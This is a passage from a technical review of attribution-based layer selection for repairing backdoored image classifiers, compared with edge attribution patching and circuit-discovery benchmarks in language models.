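The full method also improved with twenty pairs instead of one. Attack success with the Firefox trigger fell to 0.26% on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% on ImageNet, and accuracy on ImageNet recovered by about 2 points, to within 0.2 points of the unrepaired network. With the Phoenix trigger, attack success was 0.16% on CIFAR-10 and 1.73% on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues give no results for a final-layer edit with twenty pairs on these datasets, so the full method's advantage might shrink or disappear with more pairs.

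For the spurious Firefox logo, twenty pairs reduced the accuracy gap to 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet. The experiments with a spurious Phoenix logo did not include a final-layer edit. In those experiments, the full method with twenty pairs reduced the gap from 2.48 to 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.75 to 2.83 on ImageNet. For the one-pair result on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues list 93.35% accuracy without the logo and 86.42% with it, but mark the difference as an increase of 6.93 points. Either they swapped the two figures or the edit overshot and made the network less accurate with the logo than without it.

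The repairs also worked well on other versions of a trigger. On the network trained with four levels of logo visibility, a repair using a single pair at 50% visibility reduced attack success from between 95% and 99% to between 5% and 8% at every level. In another test, the researchers planted the logo in five positions and repaired the network using one photo with the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from over 99% to 6.4% at that position and to between 9.0% and 9.5% at three others. A pruning method, which switches off neurons related to the trigger, left at least 27% of attacks successful in every case. These tests support the rank-one edit, but they didn't include a version that edits the final layer, so they don't show whether choosing the layer helped.

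### Choosing a layer or editing several

The full method can change several layers over several rounds, which gives it another advantage over the final-layer edit. Yang and colleagues state in their earlier preprint that the number of rounds is typically smaller than the number of layers, which still allows up to seven rounds for a ResNet-18. Some or all of the improvement could come from the extra rounds, regardless of which layers they change.

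Yang and colleagues don't report results for a single edit at the layer with the highest score. They describe this edit in their method section and call it "static", but in their experiments the word means an edit to the final layer. Comparing one edit at the highest-scoring layer with one at the final layer would show what the choice of layer adds. Repeating the final-layer edit for as many rounds as the full method uses would then show the effect of the extra rounds.

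They also report no control with randomly chosen layers. For single edits, this control would need no new experiments, because they already edited every layer separately for the recall test. The average result over the eight layers of a ResNet-18 is the expected result of a random choice, and the best of the eight is the most that any method of choosing one layer could achieve. The result at the highest-scoring layer could be compared with both. For the full method, the control would pick a random layer in each round and keep the number of rounds and the accuracy budget the same. The control is worth running because random locations often worked as well as carefully chosen ones in Wang and Veitch's experiment on attention heads.

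There is some evidence that editing more layers helps by itself. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired vision transformers that classify medical images. Editing more layers corrected more errors but also lowered accuracy on other images more. The same trade-off might explain the full method's results on ImageNet with the Firefox trigger, where it stopped more attacks but lost more accuracy.

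### Replications and related methods

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the recall test. CVPR, a major computer vision conference, accepted the paper in February 2026. Yang's homepage lists the paper with the label "Code/bibtex", so there may be code that a replication could use. The recall table is the same in the paper and the earlier preprint. In both versions, the researchers did not test how well the score tracks the expected reduction in the prediction gap, though they could have calculated this for the same networks.

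Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, also rank layers by attributions, but they compare two networks instead of two photos when repairing a network with a planted trigger. They run the same photo with the trigger through the faulty network and a clean one, and compute each layer's attributions with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to the Shapley values of game theory. A layer's score is the average absolute difference between the two networks' attributions. They then pick out the neurons that differ most in the top-ranked layers, and search for better weights with an evolutionary algorithm.

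This comes closer to identifying which layer learned the fault, but it requires a clean network. The score is also an average over features, so it favors smaller layers. If two layers have the same total difference, one with 200,000 features scores an eighth as much as one with 25,000. Sun and colleagues report an advantage of up to 10.56% over other methods in removing triggers, on a measure that combines the repair with the accuracy preserved. Those methods also change the weights differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking the layers.

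For each misclassified image, Liu and colleagues run causal tracing on the MLPs with 32 samples of noise, then edit the three layers where restoring the original features does the most to recover the probability of the correct label. This is an odd use of tracing, because the original image is itself misclassified. Restoring its features can bring back whatever support the network had for the correct label, but the layers that provide this support may not be the ones that caused the error.

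The edits still corrected 92 of 93 errors on a set of skin images and reduced test accuracy by 1 percentage point, while fine-tuning corrected all 93 and reduced it by 4. On one liver task, both methods corrected all eight errors, but accuracy fell by 4 points with the edits and by 57 with fine-tuning. As with the classifiers repaired by Yang and colleagues, much of this could come from how the edit protects other images, since it can change the weights only in directions that have little effect on 500 correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with random layers or with three fixed layers, so their results don't show how much the tracing contributed.

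## Tests of the same formula in language models

Yang and colleagues tested their choice of layer on about a dozen image classifiers. The formula behind their attributions has a much longer test record in language models, where researchers call it edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and use it to find the parts of a model that matter for a task. Those experiments involve no layer score or weight edit, so they test how good the attributions are, but not whether the layer score uses them well.

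### The formula under another name

Researchers in this field treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, has 32,491 edges. Activation patching can test each edge by swapping in its value from a corrupted prompt, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node u to node v, it multiplies the change in u's output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the model's output with respect to v's input, taken at the clean prompt.

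This single gradient can be zero even when the edge matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over m points on a straight line between the two prompts. Words have no halfway point, so the line runs between the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. To score a node instead of an edge, we take the gradient with respect to the node's own output. For each feature of the node, this gives

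(h(1) − h(0)) · (1/m) Σₖ g(k/m), for k = 1 to m,

which is endpoint-difference attribution with prompts in place of photos. This is the formula that Wu and colleagues compared with conductance. Tests on edges are also informative about nodes, because a node's output is simply added to the input of every later node. By the chain rule, the node's score is the sum of the scores of the edges that leave it.

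The mistake in Lemma 3 also appears in work on language models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes EAP-IG, lists completeness among the method's properties. Completeness holds for the word representations at the ends of the integration path, but in later layers the sum of the node scores can differ from the output gap by the same covariances as in an image classifier.

### Circuits and faithfulness

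A circuit is a small part of the graph that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. To test one, researchers run the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of the prediction gap that remains, so a circuit that reproduces the whole gap scores 1. This fraction is calculated in the same way as the fraction of the gap that a patch recovers.

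Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In the best-known task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so nothing in the prompt determines whether Mary or John is the recipient.

| Task | EAP-IG circuits compared with EAP circuits |
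| --- | --- |
| Naming the recipient | About as faithful, both levelling off near 0.6 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" after a profession | About as faithful, both passing 0.8 |
| Completing a year later than the one given | About 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Naming the country of a capital city | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | Much higher, as EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges |
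| Naming the category of an object | Much higher, with a gap that widened in larger circuits |

EAP-IG was never clearly worse than EAP. Its advantage on verb agreement came largely from one connection, from the word representations to the first MLP. EAP scored this connection too low, so many of the heads it selected had no input. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods differed noticeably.

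The recipient task shows the limits of both methods. The model's logit for the right name was 3.80 higher than its logit for the wrong one on clean prompts, and 0.03 higher on corrupted ones. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 keeps a difference of about 2.3. Circuits chosen by activation patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, which is a difference of about 3.0, so the gradient estimates must have been wrong for some important edges.

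This shortfall appeared only when Hanna and colleagues scored the edges by their effect on the logit difference, not when they used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of output probabilities has moved. The choice of output number can therefore affect the formula's accuracy, and Yang and colleagues leave this choice open.

### Two gradients at the right points

The number of points on the line matters for repairs because Yang and colleagues use only two. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 points on three of their tasks. With two points, EAP-IG produced an unfaithful circuit on the years task and behaved like plain EAP on the recipient task. With three or more, the circuits were about equally good. Hanna and colleagues chose five to leave a margin.

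With m = 2, the formula above takes gradients at the halfway point and at the clean prompt. The sum printed by Yang and colleagues uses the same points, so the version that failed on the years is the one they use for photos.

Another way of using two gradients did much better. Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradient at the clean prompt with the gradient at the corrupted prompt and used no points in between. Only on verb agreement did five-point EAP-IG beat this average. In the earlier example with h = u² and f = h², the two choices give these totals:

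| Stage | Points at 1/2 and 1 | Points at 0 and 1 | Exact gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input u | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden feature h | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Output f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints also avoids blended inputs, since the model could really receive both endpoints. It takes no more computation than the two points Yang and colleagues use, so it would be easy to try. But if a network switches abruptly from tench to agama, its output may be flat at both ends of the fade. Both gradients would then be near zero, and the average would miss the switch. For the S-shaped output 3h² − 2h³, the attribution would be exactly zero.

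Surprisingly few points are enough, given that integrated gradients on images usually needs at least 20. Hanna and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a clean and a corrupted prompt may be much closer together than a photo and a black picture. The same would apply to a photo with and without a logo. The other is that finding a circuit may not require accurate scores, as long as the most important edges rank near the top. In that case, three points might be too few for a layer score, which depends on the sizes of the attributions.

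### Agreement with activation patching

EAP and EAP-IG are both meant to approximate activation patching, and the evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG does so more closely. EAP-IG's scores had a linear correlation with patching of over 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But the average errors of the two methods were nearly the same.

When Hanna and colleagues compared rankings of all the edges, EAP's ranking agreed with patching's significantly better than EAP-IG's did. But most of those edges hardly matter. Among the top 50 or fewer, EAP-IG's list overlapped more with patching's, which probably explains why EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful.

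For a repair, this is encouraging about the largest attributions but less so about the smaller ones. A sum over 25,000 features includes many small attributions, and their errors can add up.

A circuit can also include most of the right nodes and still be unfaithful. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for the recipient task by hand, and the smallest EAP circuit that included 90% of that circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of zero. Similarly, a list of features that looks right to an expert could still omit one that the prediction depends on.

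### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on four models and four kinds of task, from naming the recipient to school science questions. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised the curve of faithfulness against circuit size in two ways. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer.

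They also trained a small transformer to solve the recipient task with a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model, they report how often an edge in the circuit scores higher than an edge outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and guessing should get about 0.5. The other columns in the table are averages over the eleven combinations of model and task that every listed method completed.

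| Method | CMD | CPR | Known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, line between the inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, line between the activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Plain gradient, single features | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients, single features | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG had the best averages on both CMD and CPR when the line ran between the inputs, as in the formula of Yang and colleagues. This version beat EAP on CPR in all eleven combinations, but on CMD it was better in four, worse in three and level in four. Averaging gradients along the line therefore helps more with finding the parts that support an answer than with reproducing everything the model does.

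With five points on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, drawing the line between the activations takes about 160 runs, compared with 5 for the line between the inputs. The extra runs brought little benefit. On the science questions in Llama, the line between the activations did much worse, with a CMD of 0.30 on the easier set and 0.37 on the harder one, compared with 0.11 and 0.22 for the line between the inputs. In the other nine combinations, the line between the activations had a slightly lower average CMD, 0.04 against 0.05. It was better in four of them, level in four and worse in one.

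The order was different in the model with the known circuit. The activation-space version did best, and EAP-IG along the line between the inputs did no better than EAP. A difference of 0.02 means little, though, because this was a single small model. Activation patching scored only 0.28, worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues point out that patching tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Patching was also so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Agreement with patching is therefore an imperfect test of an attribution method.

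The single-feature rows are the closest to what Yang and colleagues compute, since both score individual numbers in the hidden layers. Their poor results are partly due to the benchmark's rules, under which every edge leaving a feature counts towards the size of the circuit. Comparing the two rows avoids this problem. Integrated gradients had a lower CMD than the plain gradient in ten of the eleven combinations.

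### Combining and replacing EAP-IG

The benchmark became an open competition in 2025 (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*), and its leaderboard still accepts entries. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those from edge pruning, a slower method that is trained to find which edges it can remove. On three combinations of model and task, their entry had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG.

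Mondorf and colleagues report that EAP-IG and the combination tie on CMD, at 0.03. But their EAP-IG figures match those that Mueller and colleagues give for the activation-space version. With the figures for the version that uses the line between the inputs, EAP-IG would average 0.04, slightly behind the combination. Averaging several methods might also make attributions for a repair more reliable, and it takes little compute compared with training.

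RelP, short for relevance patching, multiplies a feature's change by a gradient from a simplified copy of the model, in which the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each MLP keep the values they had on the clean prompt. It needs only one backward pass because it doesn't average gradients along a line, as integrated gradients does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies RelP to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour on verb agreement, and RelP outperformed activation-space integrated gradients, which used ten passes, in almost every setting.

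The advantage is less clear on the benchmark. RelP had an average CMD of 0.08 on the Llama tasks, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG along the line between the inputs, but plain EAP also scored 0.08.

RelP also loses completeness when the baseline is a corrupted input. The proof in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* covers a baseline of zero and relies on halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two features. Take f(a, b) = a × b again, with a corrupted input of (1, 1) and a clean one of (3, 2). The halved gradients at the clean input are 1 for a and 1.5 for b, and the changes are 2 and 1, so the attributions are 2 and 1.5. They add up to 3.5, but the output changes by 5. Anyone who used RelP for a repair would still have to check whether each layer's attributions add up to the change in output.

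Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use no corrupted prompts, because the choice of corruption can change which circuit a method finds. They average the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over several paraphrases of each prompt. In each layer, they look for directions that recur across prompts and rank the heads and MLP matrices by their share in those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method did about as well as the EAP methods or better.

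A method of this kind would be useful for failures with no clean counterpart, but it can't explain a single failure. It finds what many prompts have in common, so it needs a collection of similar failures.

### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the recipient task, separately for each prompt. The effects varied widely between prompts of the same kind. EAP added its own estimation errors, and small changes in the prompts or settings then led to very different circuits.

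Méloux and colleagues treat this variation as a warning about circuits meant to describe a whole task. For explaining one failure, the variation is partly a reason to study that input on its own. The patching effect for a given pair of inputs is a definite quantity that anyone can compute exactly, and if it really differs between inputs, an average over many prompts would hide what happened in this one. But the estimation errors are a problem, because they can't be averaged out with a single pair.

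Replacing the formula with conductance made the results somewhat more repeatable but not more accurate. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, found a circuit for each and compared the circuits. In four models and three tasks, the circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful.

Neither formula could remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for verb agreement whose circuits hardly overlapped. Averaging over both groups would produce a circuit that describes neither well. The equivalent for images might be a logo that the network processes differently on plain and busy backgrounds, where one pair of photos would show only one of these processes.

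### From many prompts to one input

Hanna and colleagues averaged each edge's score over between 190 and 2,000 prompts before ranking the edges, so their finding that three points are enough may not hold for a single pair. Another problem for single inputs is a small gap between the model's outputs on the clean and corrupted versions. Wu and colleagues traced extremely poor faithfulness scores on individual prompts to such gaps, because dividing by a small gap greatly magnifies minor discrepancies. It would be sensible to check that the gap is large before explaining it.

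Comparisons between layers carry over better to language models. EAP-IG ranks edges from every depth of the model together, and circuits built from that ranking are often faithful. This would be unlikely if the missing covariances seriously distorted the comparison between early and late layers. However, EAP-IG adds up a node's signed attributions, whereas Yang and colleagues take the length of the attribution vector. A node with attributions of 7 and 5 gets the same EAP-IG score as one with 40 and −28. EAP-IG's success therefore supports ranking by signed totals, which the layer score doesn't use.

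In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to explaining one input. They used the node version of EAP-IG on five models to compute a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks. Each circuit was the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They ran the experiment once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and once with single MLP neurons.

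| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

At the level of whole blocks, the circuits were nearly the same for every example and differed little between tasks. In some models, most of the circuit consisted of MLP blocks, which accounted for 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. At the level of neurons, the circuits were specific to the task but varied between examples.

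The circuit found also depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, while circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

A layer is an even larger unit than a block, so a ranking of layers might also be much the same for every input. These tests used language models doing ordinary tasks, and a planted logo may well leave a more distinctive trace. An easy check is to score the layers on a few pairs with unrelated failures. If the same layer ranks first every time, its high score probably reflects how the network is built rather than what went wrong with the photo.
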